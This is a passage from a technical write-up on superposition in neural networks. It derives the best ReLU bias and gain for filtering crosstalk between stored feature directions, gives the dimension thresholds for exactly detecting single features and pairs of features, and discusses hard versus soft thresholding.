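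L_absent ≈ σ² · [(1 + β²)·Q(β) − β·φ(β)]

where φ(β) is the height of the standard normal curve at β, and Q(β) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds β. Without a bias, the bracket equals 0.5, because the ReLU removes the negative half of the crosstalk and leaves the positive half. At β = 1 it is 0.075, at β = 2 it is 0.0058, and at β = 3 it is 0.0002. Each further standard deviation removes a larger fraction of what was left, because the tail of the normal distribution falls off roughly like e^(−β²/2).

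For a present feature, we can ignore the ReLU as long as σ is small compared with typical activation strengths, because few activations then lie near the cutoff. The output is g(v + η) − βσ, and its average squared error is

L_present ≈ average of ((g − 1)v − βσ)² + σ²

The final σ² comes from crosstalk in the readings of active features, which the bias shifts but cannot remove. The rest is distortion that the bias and the gain cause together.

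### What the gain can and cannot repair

With a gain of 1, the distortion costs β²σ², because every active feature loses βσ. A higher gain gives back (g − 1)v, which is more for strong features than for weak ones. Choosing the gain is therefore a small regression problem: find the multiple of v that best matches the constant βσ. The answer is

g − 1 = βσ · v̄ / (var + v̄²)

where v̄ is the mean strength of an active feature and var is the variance of its strength. The distortion that remains after this choice is

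β²σ² · ρ, with ρ = var / (var + v̄²)

If every active feature has the same strength, as on/off features do, ρ is zero and the gain corrects all the shrinkage. The cutoff can then be much higher. If strengths are uniformly distributed between zero and any maximum, ρ is 1/4, and the gain removes three quarters of the squared error that the bias causes in active features.

Suppose feature strengths v are uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. The bias subtracts βσ from every feature, and the best gain adds back 0.75·βσ·v. A feature at strength 4/3 therefore comes out correct, a very weak one loses almost the full βσ, and one at strength 2 comes out too large by βσ/2. A higher gain would slightly reduce the error on weak features but increase it on strong ones.

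Guo and colleagues varied the spread of strengths in trained networks with 10,000 features, 16 of them active on average, keeping the mean strength at 1. The loss rose with the variance, as the formula predicts.

### Solving for the best bias

Putting the two terms together gives the error per feature:

L ≈ σ² · { (1 − p)·[(1 + β²)·Q(β) − β·φ(β)] + p·[1 + ρβ²] }

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero, and replacing 1 − p by 1, leaves

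φ(β) − β·Q(β) = pρβ

Multiplying both sides by σ turns the left side into the average output of an absent feature, and the right side into p times the average amount by which active features still come out too small. Gradient descent stops moving a bias when these two quantities are equal.

For a worked example, take the networks of Guo and colleagues described earlier, with n = 10,000 features, k = 50 active on average and strengths uniform between 0 and 2. Then p = 0.005 and ρ = 1/4, so the right side is 0.00125β. The equation has no closed solution, but a few trial values are enough:

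- At β = 2, the left side is 0.0085 and the right side 0.0025, so the bias should be more negative.
- At β = 3, the left side is 0.0004 and the right side 0.0038, so it should be less negative.
- At β = 2.37, both sides are 0.0030.

The best bias is therefore about −2.4σ. The table shows how the error changes around it, in units of σ² per feature.

| β | Absent features with a nonzero output, per input | Error from absent features | Error from present features | Total |
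|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,975 | 0.49750 | 0.00500 | 0.50250 |
| 1 | 1,579 | 0.07496 | 0.00625 | 0.08121 |
| 2 | 226 | 0.00574 | 0.01000 | 0.01574 |
| 2.37 | 88 | 0.00183 | 0.01202 | 0.01385 |
| 3 | 13 | 0.00020 | 0.01625 | 0.01645 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.00000 | 0.02500 | 0.02500 |

At leading order, the best bias gives an error about 36 times lower than no bias. Setting β = 1 already cuts the error by a factor of six, which is most of the reduction. The error changes little near the optimum, and a bias of −2σ or −3σ gives an error less than 20% above the minimum.

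The best filter still lets through about 88 false positives on an average input, more than the 50 features that are really active. These add little to the error because their average size after the soft threshold is only a third of σ. At the optimum, false positives make up 13% of the error, crosstalk in the readings of active features makes up 36%, and the bias's distortion of genuine activations makes up the remaining half. A network trained on squared error therefore has too low a cutoff for listing which features are present.

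### How much of this survives at realistic widths

The factor of 36 is a limit for small σ, and the example reaches it only if the network has nearly as many dimensions as features. With 1,000 dimensions, σ is about 0.245. A network with no bias and a gain near 1 would then have an error of 0.030 per feature, several times the 0.0066 from storing nothing. Training would reduce this error by shrinking the gain.

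Cowsik and colleagues give the best gain for any cutoff without assuming that σ is small. It is the ordinary regression coefficient

g = E[x·R] / E[R²], with R = ReLU(x + η − θ)

where E denotes the average over inputs. In the example with 1,000 dimensions and no bias, this comes to 0.18. The network turns all its outputs down to less than a fifth of their readings, and its error is 0.0055, barely better than storing nothing.

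If we also optimize the cutoff, and still account for the ReLU's effect on weak activations, the best cutoff is about 0.61, or 2.5σ. The gain is then about 1.5, the bias is about −0.92, and the error is about 0.0011, a fifth of the error of the best network without a bias. With 5,000 dimensions, σ falls to 0.08 and the error is about 22 times smaller than that of the best network without a bias.

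The best cutoff stays close to 2.4 or 2.5 standard deviations in both cases, so the simple leading-order formula still predicts it well. The formula predicts the error less reliably because it ignores the genuine activations that the cutoff deletes. When strengths are uniform between 0 and 2, a cutoff of 0.61 deletes close to a third of them. For 1,000 dimensions, the formula predicts an error of 0.0008, which is about a fifth too low.

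### Why rarer features need higher cutoffs

The frequency p appears only on the right side of the optimum condition. As features become rarer, the bias's damage to genuine activations matters less, while false positives matter about as much as before. The best β therefore rises until the tail of the crosstalk has shrunk to match.

How fast it rises follows from the shape of the normal curve. For large β, the left side of the condition is close to φ(β)/β². Taking logarithms gives

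β² ≈ 2 ln(n/k) − 2 ln(√(2π)·ρβ³)

The first term eventually outgrows the second, which leaves the asymptotic result of Guo and colleagues:

β = √(2 ln(n/k))

Cowsik and colleagues reached the same scaling with a rougher argument. They set the gain to 1 and bounded the error on absent features by ½σ²·e^(−θ²/2σ²). For this bound to shrink as fast as p, the exponential has to be about as small as p, so the cutoff θ must be of order σ√(ln(1/p)).

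The second term in the formula for β² becomes negligible very slowly, though. In the example, the asymptotic formula gives 3.3, while the numerical solution is 2.4. A bias chosen with the formula would have about a third more error than the best one. The next table compares the formula with the numerical solution for strengths distributed uniformly from zero.

| A feature is active on one input in | Best β | √(2 ln(n/k)) |
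|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.4 | 5.3 |

The formula still overshoots by about a fifth for features that appear once in a million inputs. It describes the trend correctly, but solving the condition numerically is a better way to set an actual bias.

"Higher" here means higher relative to the crosstalk. If n grows while k and d stay fixed, and n is already much larger than d, the crosstalk hardly changes and the cutoff itself rises. If k falls in a network of fixed size, σ shrinks with √k, much faster than β grows, so the cutoff βσ falls. With 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions, going from 50 active features to 10 raises the best β from 2.4 to 2.8 but lowers βσ from 0.58 to 0.31. This explains why the thresholds that Jermyn and colleagues measured were lower on sparser inputs.

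The rule of thumb from Liu and colleagues, a bias about as large as a typical overlap, doesn't work when many features are active. Their formula is for one active feature at a time, so the crosstalk is a single overlap times an activation. With 50 active features at these strengths, σ is about eight times the typical overlap, and the best bias is close to twenty times that overlap.

### The size of the error that remains

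For large β, the distortion term pρβ²σ² dominates the error. When n is much larger than d, σ² is approximately k(var + v̄²)/d. Substituting this and the asymptotic β gives the loss formula of Guo and colleagues:

L ≈ 2·var·(k²/(nd))·ln(n/k)

The sum var + v̄² cancels with the denominator of ρ, leaving only the variance of the strengths. The error is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions. It grows roughly with the square of k, because each additional active feature adds crosstalk and is itself subject to distortion by the bias. Guo and colleagues found both trends in trained networks wide enough to store every feature. In narrower networks, leaving some features out is better.

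Multiplying the per-feature error by n gives the total error over all features, and n appears in this total only inside the logarithm. Storing a hundred times as many features, with the same number active at once, adds 2·ln(100) ≈ 9.2 to β² and does not change the rest of the formula. This slow growth makes superposition with a filter efficient on sparse inputs.

For the example with 1,000 dimensions, the formula gives an error of 0.0009 per feature. This is close to the leading-order figure of 0.0008, partly by luck. The formula's β is too high, which overstates the distortion, but the formula also leaves out false positives and the crosstalk on active features. Leaving out that crosstalk matters most when strengths barely vary. With no variance, the formula gives zero, although an error of pσ² remains.

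Cowsik and colleagues proved an upper bound on the loss with the same dependence on p and d/n, and a lower bound that differs only by logarithmic factors. The lower bound also covers other functions that act on one reading at a time, so replacing the ReLU with one of them can't improve the scaling much.

### The classical threshold for noisy data

Statisticians met a version of this problem decades earlier. They had n noisy measurements, most of them of quantities equal to zero, and wanted to estimate all of them. Donoho and Johnstone's well-known threshold, from the early 1990s, is

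σ√(2 ln n)

The largest of n independent noise values is typically about this size, so the threshold removes nearly all the noise, and setting it doesn't require knowing how many quantities are nonzero. For n = 10,000, the threshold is 4.3σ. In the worked example, it would produce a false positive on fewer than one input in ten, but it would remove so much of the genuine activations that the error would be about twice the minimum.

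Knowing how many quantities are nonzero allows a better threshold. Abramovich, Benjamini and colleagues (2005) give it as σ√(2 ln(n/n₀)) in *Adapting to Unknown Sparsity by controlling the False Discovery Rate*, where n₀ of the n quantities are nonzero. With n₀ = k, this is the asymptotic formula for β. For 10,000 quantities, the threshold is 3.72σ if 10 are nonzero and 3.03σ if 100 are. They note that the fixed √(2 ln n) threshold reduces the error at the right rate as n grows, but with a worse constant.

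Their simulation shows how much a wrong guess about sparsity can increase the error. Ten of 10,000 quantities had the value 5.21, the rest were zero, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. With the appropriate threshold of 3.72, the absolute errors added up to 14.4. With 3.03, the threshold appropriate for 100 nonzero quantities, they added up to 70.0, and the squared error rose nearly sixfold.

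The toy model's error curve is much flatter than that because the simulation used hard thresholding. With a threshold of 3.03, a noise value of 3.1 contributes its full size under hard thresholding but only 0.07 under soft thresholding. A hard threshold therefore has to be set further out in the tail of the noise distribution. At 2.37σ, absent features would add about 36 times as much error with a hard threshold as with a soft one.

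The two theories also minimise different errors. Abramovich and colleagues minimise the worst-case error over all sparse signals, since they know neither the sparsity nor the strengths. Training minimises the average error on sampled inputs, so the bias depends on how often features occur and how strong they are, without anyone having to supply those values.

### The formula against a trained network

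The 512-feature network described earlier allows a direct check. Cowsik and colleagues trained it on inputs in which each feature is active 4.5% of the time, with strengths uniform between 0 and 1, and measured a gain of 1.29 ± 0.01 and a bias of −0.18 ± 0.01. The ranges are one standard deviation across features, which training did not force to share the same gain or bias.

For strengths uniform between 0 and 1, the best gain is 1 + 1.5βσ. With a bias of −0.18, this is 1.27, close to the measured 1.29. In theory, the output is correct at a strength of 2/3, compared with about 0.62 in the trained network. The network's cutoff is 0.14, so about one in seven genuine activations would produce no output even without crosstalk.

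This agreement is a little closer than the approximation should produce. The regression formula, which doesn't assume a small bias, gives a gain of only 1.24 for a cutoff of 0.14 and no crosstalk. A negative average crosstalk could explain the difference. If the overlaps average −1/(n − 1), as Guo and colleagues found in their networks, the 23 active features lower each reading by about 0.02, and the effective cutoff is 0.16. The formula then gives 1.29, though fluctuating crosstalk would lower this slightly.

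Cowsik and colleagues observe that an output with a larger gain also needs a larger bias, and that both generally vary less across features in larger networks.

Their strongest evidence that only g, b and σ matter comes from untrained weights. They started from a Hadamard matrix, a square array of +1 and −1 whose rows are all perpendicular, and built overlaps from d of its rows, chosen at random. This makes σ as small as possible for the given n and d. They then chose the gain and bias numerically. The loss was essentially the same as in trained networks over a range of widths, although the overlaps formed a regular fractal pattern (the "Persian rug" of the title) that the trained weights lack.

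### Features that are more frequent than others

Real features differ greatly in how often they occur. The optimum condition gives one reason why frequent features have less negative biases, as Guo and colleagues found. At the same level of crosstalk, the best β is 2.4 for a feature active on one input in 200 and 2.8 for a feature active on one in 1,000.

Frequent features also have less crosstalk to filter out, as noted earlier. Guo and colleagues measure each feature's share of a dimension with a leverage score between 0 and 1. The scores add up to d, the number of dimensions, so in a network with 10,000 equally frequent features and 1,000 dimensions, each feature has a tenth of a dimension. The variance of the crosstalk on a feature is inversely proportional to its score, so doubling the score lowers the crosstalk's standard deviation by about 30%.

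They then worked out that a small increase in one feature's frequency raises its best score, moves its best bias towards zero and shortens its best direction. The direction becomes shorter because a smaller bias needs less gain to make up for it. Rare features therefore have the longest directions among those the network stores.

Trained networks with 10,000 features and 10 active on average changed in all three of these ways at every width tested, but by less than predicted. The calculation assumes that frequencies differ only slightly, whereas the most frequent feature in these networks occurred about five times as often as the average. It also assumes that each feature's crosstalk comes evenly from all the others. Liu and colleagues had found that the directions of frequent features tend to have small, nearly equal overlaps with one another, so it also matters which features the crosstalk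 comes from.

Total error is lower when some features occur more often than others, because the network can give more capacity to the most frequent ones. A single shared bias would remove part of this advantage.

### Where the normal approximation breaks down

A normal distribution fits the crosstalk worst in the positive tail. Guo and colleagues reconstructed the crosstalk by sampling overlaps from trained networks, multiplying them by random activation strengths and summing the products. In networks with few dimensions relative to features, the result was close to normally distributed. With more dimensions, it became lopsided and had a thinner positive tail.

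The variance was already at its theoretical minimum in these networks, so training could reduce the error further only by changing the distribution's shape. The normal approximation doesn't include this change, so its predicted loss is slightly too high. When Guo and colleagues used the reconstructed distribution instead, the calculated loss matched the trained one. Treating the crosstalk as random noise, independent of the feature's own activation, was therefore not the main source of the prediction's error.

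They expect the gap to close in very large, very sparse networks. The lopsidedness depends mainly on d/n and disappears as this ratio goes to zero. They lacked the compute to train networks large enough to see the loss settle directly, so they extrapolated from smaller ones. The extrapolated values approached the prediction.

The worked example also uses one value of σ for all inputs. With independent features and 50 active on average, the number active varies by about 7 from input to input, which changes σ by about 7% and barely moves the best bias. The number varies far more when features tend to switch on together. In networks with 20 active features on average, Guo and colleagues found that the loss rose roughly in proportion to the variance of the number of active features when the variance was small.

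## Choosing a cutoff that detects on/off features without error

As the worked example showed, a bias chosen to minimize squared error lets through too many false positives for a later layer that depends on exactly which features are present. Exact detection is impossible when genuine activations can be arbitrarily weak, so we assume that every feature is either absent or active at strength 1. An output is correct if it is zero for an absent feature and any positive value for a present one. The network handles an input correctly if all n outputs are correct.

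### The window for the bias

Take one output, with gain g, and let k be the largest number of features that can be active at once. When the output's own feature is absent, the output is zero only if the crosstalk is at most −b. The crosstalk is at its worst when the active features are the k with the largest positive overlaps. Let P be the sum of those overlaps. When the feature is present, at most k − 1 others are active with it, and they lower its reading most if they have the most negative overlaps. If the sizes of those overlaps add up to N, the reading drops to g − N. A bias is therefore right for every input if and only if

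P ≤ −b < g − N

Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that this condition is exact. If P + N is at least g for any feature, the window is empty and no bias works. You can check the condition with one sorted list of overlaps per feature, without trying every combination of active features.

In the pentagon with directions of length one, the window for a single active feature runs from 0.309 to 1. For two active features, P is 0.618 and N is 0.809, so −b would have to be at least 0.618 and less than 0.191, which is impossible. These two bounds are the readings from the earlier failure, in which features 1 and 3 were active but feature 2 had the largest reading.

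The earlier example of 50 features in 25 dimensions, with overlaps of 1/7 or −1/7, has more room. Its directions add up to zero, so each feature's 49 overlaps sum to −1, which means 21 are positive and 28 are negative. With up to three active features, P is 3/7 and N is 2/7, and any −b from 3/7 up to just below 5/7 is right for every input. With up to four, −b would have to be at least 4/7 and also less than 4/7, so no cutoff is right for every input.

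Yet with a cutoff of 6/7, the network recovers all six active features in the input described earlier. With six features active, the crosstalk on an absent feature cannot exceed 6/7, so this cutoff rules out false positives. It keeps a present feature only if at least three of its five overlaps with the other active features are positive, which happens to be true of all six features in that input.

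The same cutoff fails on many simpler inputs. If only two features are active and their overlap is negative, both readings are exactly 6/7 and both outputs are zero. This happens for 28 of every 49 pairs. Recovering one input with six active features is therefore a much weaker result than guaranteeing recovery of every input with three.

### What a guarantee for every input costs

For evenly spread directions like these, where all overlaps have the same size, Ivanitskiy and colleagues derive the limit exactly. It is half of

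√(d(n − 1)/(n − d))

with the root rounded up and the half rounded down. When n is much larger than d, this is about ½√d, or 16 active features in 1,000 dimensions. The square root arises because the worst input makes k overlaps of about 1/√d add up with the same sign. Their sum, k/√d, stays below a fixed margin only if k is at most of order √d.

Perfectly even arrangements exist only for certain values of n and d, and random directions allow fewer active features because some of their overlaps are much larger than average. Ivanitskiy and colleagues place the limit on active features for random directions between order √(d/ln n) and order √d. With 10,000 random unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions, the typical size of the largest overlaps suggests a limit of about four active features.

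Better directions or separate readout weights cannot improve the scaling much. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that, for any directions and any linear readouts, reading every feature to a fixed accuracy on every input takes at least on the order of k²·ln(n/k)/ln k dimensions. On the order of k²·ln n dimensions is enough. They also prove that the lower bound still holds when the readout adds a bias and an activation function such as the ReLU, even for on/off features.

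The proof uses a table of every readout's response to every feature. The table has rank at most d and ones on its diagonal, so when d is small it must have some large entries elsewhere. The same is true for any large subset of the features, so large entries are common, and some readout must respond strongly to at least 2k wrong features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so they add up when an input activates those k features.

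The stored vector still contains the information that the cutoff fails to extract. Classical results in compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that on the order of k·ln(n/k) dimensions are enough to recover every input exactly. But the decoder then has to find the activations with the smallest total size that reproduce the stored vector, which a single ReLU layer can't do. Shi and colleagues therefore argue that a claim about recovery needs to specify both the inputs and the readout procedure.

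### Random inputs allow many more active features

When the active features are a random selection, their overlaps mostly cancel, and crosstalk grows like √(k/d) instead of k/√d. Suppose the cutoff is at the midpoint, ½. For normally distributed crosstalk with variance k/d, the chance of exceeding ½ is roughly e^(−d/8k). Any of the n outputs could go wrong, so n·e^(−d/8k) has to be small, which requires

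d > 8k·ln n

The number of active features can therefore be of order d/ln n, far more than √d in a wide network.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a result of this kind for features that are independently active with probability k/n. They use the bias given earlier, −½ plus a correction for average crosstalk. They assume that the directions cover the space evenly and that the largest overlap is well below 1/ln n. The second assumption is hard to meet in networks of moderate size. With 10,000 features, 1,000 dimensions and a 1% chance of failure, the theorem covers an average of only three or four active features, even if every overlap has the smallest possible size of 0.03. For random directions, whose largest overlap is about 0.17, it gives no guarantee.

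Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, treats the directions as random too, so no assumption about the largest overlap is needed. For any fixed set of k active features, 8k·ln(2n/δ) dimensions are enough to keep the crosstalk in every reading below ½ with probability at least 1 − δ. With k = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, this is about 1,160 dimensions.

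The result also covers features of different strengths, provided that the largest reading of an absent feature is smaller than the strength of the weakest present feature minus the worst crosstalk on any present feature. Noise in the stored vector reduces the margin between these two values.

The bound is conservative, so Vompa also estimated failure rates with a normal approximation and compared them with simulations. The simulations used 40,000 trials for each combination of settings, with 512 to 4,096 features, 64 to 512 dimensions and 2 to 24 active features. The estimates came close to the simulated rates as failures became rare.

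### Why the midpoint is usually a poor cutoff

A cutoff of ½ gives absent and present features the same margin, so an absent feature is about as likely to cause a false positive as a present feature is to be missed. But when ten of 10,000 features are active, 9,990 outputs could produce a false positive and only ten could miss a feature. Absent features therefore need the larger margin, which means setting the cutoff above ½.

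The size of each margin follows from the most extreme crosstalk in each group, which is typically about σ√(2 ln N) for a group of N features, as in the classical threshold. Among the n − k absent features, the largest reading is therefore about σ√(2 ln(n − k)), and the smallest reading among the k present ones is about 1 − σ√(2 ln k). The cutoff has to lie between them:

σ√(2 ln(n − k)) < θ < 1 − σ√(2 ln k)

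Such a cutoff exists if σ times the sum of the two roots is less than 1. Substituting √(k/d) for σ gives the number of dimensions needed:

d ≈ k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(n − k)))²

With the cutoff fixed at ½, the largest absent reading must stay below ½, which gives d ≈ 8k·ln(n − k).

Li and colleagues prove that both formulas are sharp for random, normally distributed directions, in the limit where k and n/k grow. Above the threshold, the chance that all outputs are correct tends to one. Below the threshold for the best cutoff, the average number of errors grows without limit, even if each feature has its own readout weights and cutoff, as long as these depend only on that feature's own direction.

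For n = 10,000 and k = 10, the two roots are 4.29 and 2.15. The best cutoff is 4.29/(4.29 + 2.15) ≈ 0.67 and needs about 414 dimensions, while the midpoint needs about 737. The table gives the approximate error rates at both sizes, calculated from the distribution of readings that Li and colleagues derived.

| Dimensions | Cutoff | False positives per input | Missed features per input | Inputs with every output correct |
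|---|---|---|---|---|
| 414 | 0.50 | 7 | 0.01 | under 1% |
| 414 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.2 | about 75% |
| 737 | 0.50 | 0.1 | under 0.001 | about 90% |
| 737 | 0.63 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | about 99% |

At 414 dimensions, raising the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.67 removes nearly all the false positives but causes about one missed feature per five inputs. A quarter of inputs still produce an error, because the threshold is sharp only in the limit of many active features, and ten is far from that limit.

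With more dimensions than the minimum, the best cutoff moves back towards the middle. Li and colleagues leave equal room on both sides by setting

θ = ½ + ½σ(√(2 ln(n − k)) − √(2 ln k))

In 1,000 dimensions, this gives 0.61 for the example.

The midpoint becomes more wasteful as features become sparser. If ln k is negligible next to ln n, the best cutoff needs about 2k·ln n dimensions and the midpoint needs 8k·ln n, four times as many. At a fixed width where the best cutoff can handle n features, the midpoint can therefore handle only about n^(1/4). When ln k and ln n are nearly equal, so are their square roots, and the midpoint is about as good as any cutoff.

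The stored vector may also contain active features that this layer doesn't read. Li and colleagues show that these features, if independent, increase σ but add no outputs that could fail. If the layer reads only a quarter of the active features, the required number of dimensions quadruples. A cutoff calculated from just the features the layer reads would also be too close to the midpoint.

A decoder that does more than compare each reading with a cutoff can work with fewer dimensions. The Lasso, which searches for a sparse set of activations that fits the stored vector, needs about 2k·ln(n − k) dimensions, or 184 in the example. This advantage disappears in the very sparse limit, where the best cutoff also needs 2k·ln n.

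### Detecting pairs of features

Layers also combine features into new ones. For example, an output for "red car" might need to be positive only when "red" and "car" are both present. The simplest way to detect a pair is to add the two readings and place the cutoff between 1 and 2, since the sum is 0, 1 or 2 when there is no crosstalk. Li and colleagues study a layer that does this for every pair of stored features at once, which means about 50 million pairs for 10,000 features.

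The analysis uses two criteria for success. One requires the expected number of wrong outputs to tend to zero, and the other requires the probability that all outputs are correct to tend to one. The first is stricter because a rare input can produce so many errors that it dominates the average. The table gives the dimensions needed under each criterion, first in the very sparse limit and then for the example with n = 10,000 and k = 10.

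| Criterion | Cutoff 1.5, very sparse limit | Best cutoff, very sparse limit | Cutoff 1.5, example | Best cutoff, example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors tends to zero | 16k·ln n | 4k·ln n | 1,842 | 1,227 |
| All outputs correct with probability tending to one | 8k·ln n | 2k·ln n | 1,658 | 1,151 |

In the limit, optimising the cutoff reduces the required dimensions by a factor of four under either criterion. In the example, it reduces them by only about a third, because ln 10 is a quarter of ln 10,000, which is too large to neglect.

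The requirement for all outputs to be correct follows from the same extremes as before. The most dangerous wrong pair combines the largest reading of a present feature with the largest reading of an absent one, for a sum of about 1 + σ(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(n − k))). The weakest correct pair combines the two smallest readings of present features, for a sum of about 2 − 2σ√(2 ln k). A cutoff fits between the two sums if

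d > k(3√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(n − k)))²

With the cutoff fixed at 1.5, the wrong pair most likely to exceed it must have crosstalk below ½, which gives 4k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(n − k)))².

The expected number of errors is the sum of the error probabilities of all the pairs. There are k(n − k) pairs with exactly one present feature, and the crosstalk in each has a standard deviation of √2·σ. If the crosstalk were independent across pairs, its largest value would be about √2·σ·√(2 ln(k(n − k))). In the very sparse limit, this is √2 times the largest value on a typical input. Since the required dimensions grow with the square of the margin, this factor of √2 doubles them. The pairs are not independent, however, because they share only n readings. One absent feature with a high reading is in k pairs and can make all of them fail together, which raises the average number of errors without much raising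 the chance that an input has any.

The title of Li and colleagues' paper, *The Ball and the Box*, refers to this difference. If we plot each pair as a point whose coordinates are the crosstalk in its two readings, independent pairs would fill a disc. The real pairs combine every value from one list with every value from another, so they fill a rectangle inside the disc.

Detecting pairs of features directly takes far more dimensions than detecting single features (1,151 versus 414 in the example). A network needs only the smaller number if it detects single features first and then combines the clean results in an extra layer. In the very sparse limit, however, both tasks need about 2k·ln n dimensions with the best cutoff.

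### Exact simulations of pair detection

Li and colleagues tested the formulas by simulation without building the networks. They proved that, for normally distributed directions, all the readings depend only on one shared random length and on independent normal values. Whether every pair is correct depends only on the most extreme readings among present and absent features, which they could draw directly from the exact distribution. The computation needed to simulate an input does not depend on n or d, so they could study networks far too large to store.

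One series of simulations had 1,024 active features out of 1,024⁴, about a trillion, in 369,072 dimensions. With a cutoff of about 1.60, which leaves equal room on both sides, every output was correct on 3,984 of 4,096 inputs. With a cutoff of about 1.62, which minimizes the expected number of errors, every output was correct on 3,912 inputs. With the midpoint of 1.5 as the cutoff, that fell to only 2.

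The transition is gradual even at this size. With the cutoff that leaves equal room, the share of fully correct inputs rose from 15% in 273,387 dimensions to 83% in 328,064 and 97% in 369,072. The formula above gives about 355,000 dimensions. To get a high success rate at finite size, a designer would have to add a margin to the formula's result or calculate the success probability directly, as Li and colleagues also do.

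Another series kept the cutoff at 1.5 and increased the number of features. With 1,024⁶⁴ features, in a network with 1.5 times as many dimensions as the centre of the transition, all 4,096 simulated inputs were fully correct, but Li and colleagues calculated that the exact expected number of errors was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. A sample of thousands of inputs can miss the rare ones that cause most of the errors. No real network has that many features, but the same effect appears on a smaller scale in the network with a trillion features. In 369,072 dimensions, with a cutoff of 1.60, the average number of errors was 0.063 in the simulations and 0.327 in the exact calculation.

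Average accuracy can also be misleading in the opposite direction. In the network with 273,387 dimensions, fewer than one output in 10²¹ was wrong, but 85% of inputs had at least one wrong output. Nearly all the pairs consist of two absent features, which hardly ever cause an error. Li and colleagues prove that the fraction of wrong outputs tends to zero as d/k grows without limit, for any number of features and any fixed cutoff between 1 and 2.

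All of these thresholds were derived for inputs that are random with respect to the directions. If someone can choose the active features after seeing the directions, pair detection with a cutoff of 1.5 needs on the order of k²·ln n dimensions, as expected from the worst case for single features. The thresholds for getting every output right were also derived for normally distributed directions. Li and colleagues show that, with the cutoff at the midpoint, about 16k·ln(kn) dimensions still suffice to make the expected number of errors vanish when the entries of the directions follow other well-behaved distributions, such as random signs. They leave open whether the thresholds for getting every output right also hold for other random directions or for the directions a trained network learns.

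## Weak activations that are lost or shrunk, and how to recover them

If every active feature has strength 1, a cutoff only has to separate the readings of active features from those of absent ones. When strengths vary, a negative bias deletes weak activations and subtracts a constant from the others. A different activation function can avoid the subtraction. Deletion is harder to prevent, because crosstalk can give an absent feature a larger reading than a weakly active one.

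### How strong features hide weak ones

Take three features with directions of length one. Feature A is active at strength 1, feature B is active at strength 0.2, and feature C is absent. A overlaps with B by −0.10 and with C by 0.15, while B and C are at right angles. Overlaps this large are unusual, but a few pairs among 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions reach them. The readings are:

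- A: 1 − 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.98
- B: 0.2 − 0.10 = 0.10
- C: 0.15

Any cutoff low enough to keep B, which is present, also lets through C, which is absent. A cutoff between 0.10 and 0.15 removes B and still lets C through.

Sparse coding, the study of how to write data as a sum of a few directions, offers a condition that rules this out. Let x_min and x_max be the strengths of the weakest and strongest active features, μ the size of the largest overlap between any two features, and k the number active at once. An absent feature's reading is at most kμ·x_max. The weakest active feature has a reading of at least x_min − (k − 1)μ·x_max. A cutoff fits between these two values if

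k < ½ · (1 + (1/μ) · (x_min/x_max))

*Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding* proves that, under certain conditions, thresholding finds exactly the active features in both fully connected and convolutional layers.

This gives limits similar to the earlier ones for on/off features when strengths are equal, but much stricter ones when they differ. With the 10,000 random directions, whose largest overlap is about 0.17, the weaker of two active features must be more than half as strong as the other. With perfectly even overlaps of 0.03, the guarantee covers only two features instead of 17 if the weakest is a tenth as strong as the strongest.

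These limits are worst cases. In the example, B's reading exceeds C's once B's strength is above 0.25, but the condition requires a strength above 0.45. The same work attributes the dependence on the ratio partly to its worst-case analysis and suggests that the ratio may matter less in practice.

Strong features still hide weak ones on random inputs because they determine the size of the crosstalk. Nine features at strength 1 in 1,000 dimensions produce crosstalk with a standard deviation of about 0.095. If a tenth feature is active at strength 0.2, about 175 of the 9,990 absent features have readings above 0.2. If the nine strong features double in strength, that number rises to nearly 1,500.

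### Removing the subtraction

Hard thresholding outputs the full reading if it exceeds the threshold and zero otherwise. In the sparse-coding analysis, the error on each active feature is at most (k − 1)μ·x_max for a hard threshold, and the bound for a soft threshold is larger by the threshold. According to the analysis, networks may use the ReLU anyway because a function with a jump is harder to train.

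The table shows how much a hard threshold would help the toy model, using the earlier example of 10,000 features, 50 active on average, with strengths uniform between 0 and 2. Each row uses the best cutoff and gain for its type of threshold.

| Dimensions | Threshold | Cutoff | Genuine activations below the cutoff | Error per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Soft | 0.61 | 31% | 0.00107 |
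| 1,000 | Hard | 0.87 | 44% | 0.00098 |
| 5,000 | Soft | 0.20 | 10% | 0.000101 |
| 5,000 | Hard | 0.32 | 16% | 0.000066 |

With 1,000 dimensions, the hard threshold reduces the error by only 8%. False positives keep their full size, so the best cutoff is higher. The network then outputs strong activations correctly but deletes more weak ones. With 5,000 dimensions there is less crosstalk, so the cutoff deletes fewer activations and the error falls by about a third.

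Konda, Memisevic and Krueger (2014), in *Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features*, tried a hard threshold in autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input from a hidden layer. They had noticed that the hidden biases tend to become strongly negative. Their explanation was that each hidden unit determines both whether its direction takes part in the reconstruction and how much it contributes. A negative bias lets the unit select its direction but distorts the size of the contribution.

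The alternative from Konda and colleagues passes a reading on unchanged if it exceeds 1.0 and sets it to zero otherwise. This cutoff is fixed and shared by all units, so it needs no gradient. When training the weights, they ignored the jump at the cutoff and used a derivative of one above it and zero below it. After training, they replaced the cutoff with a ReLU without a bias, which brings back the weak activations along with the crosstalk.

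On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this autoencoder reached 64.1% accuracy after further training on the labels. A contractive autoencoder, an older type with an explicit penalty, reached 63.9% when it also used a ReLU without a bias at test time. Dropping the bias after training therefore seems to have mattered more than the function used during training. Classification accuracy doesn't measure whether individual feature strengths are correct.

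### Shrinkage from a sparsity penalty

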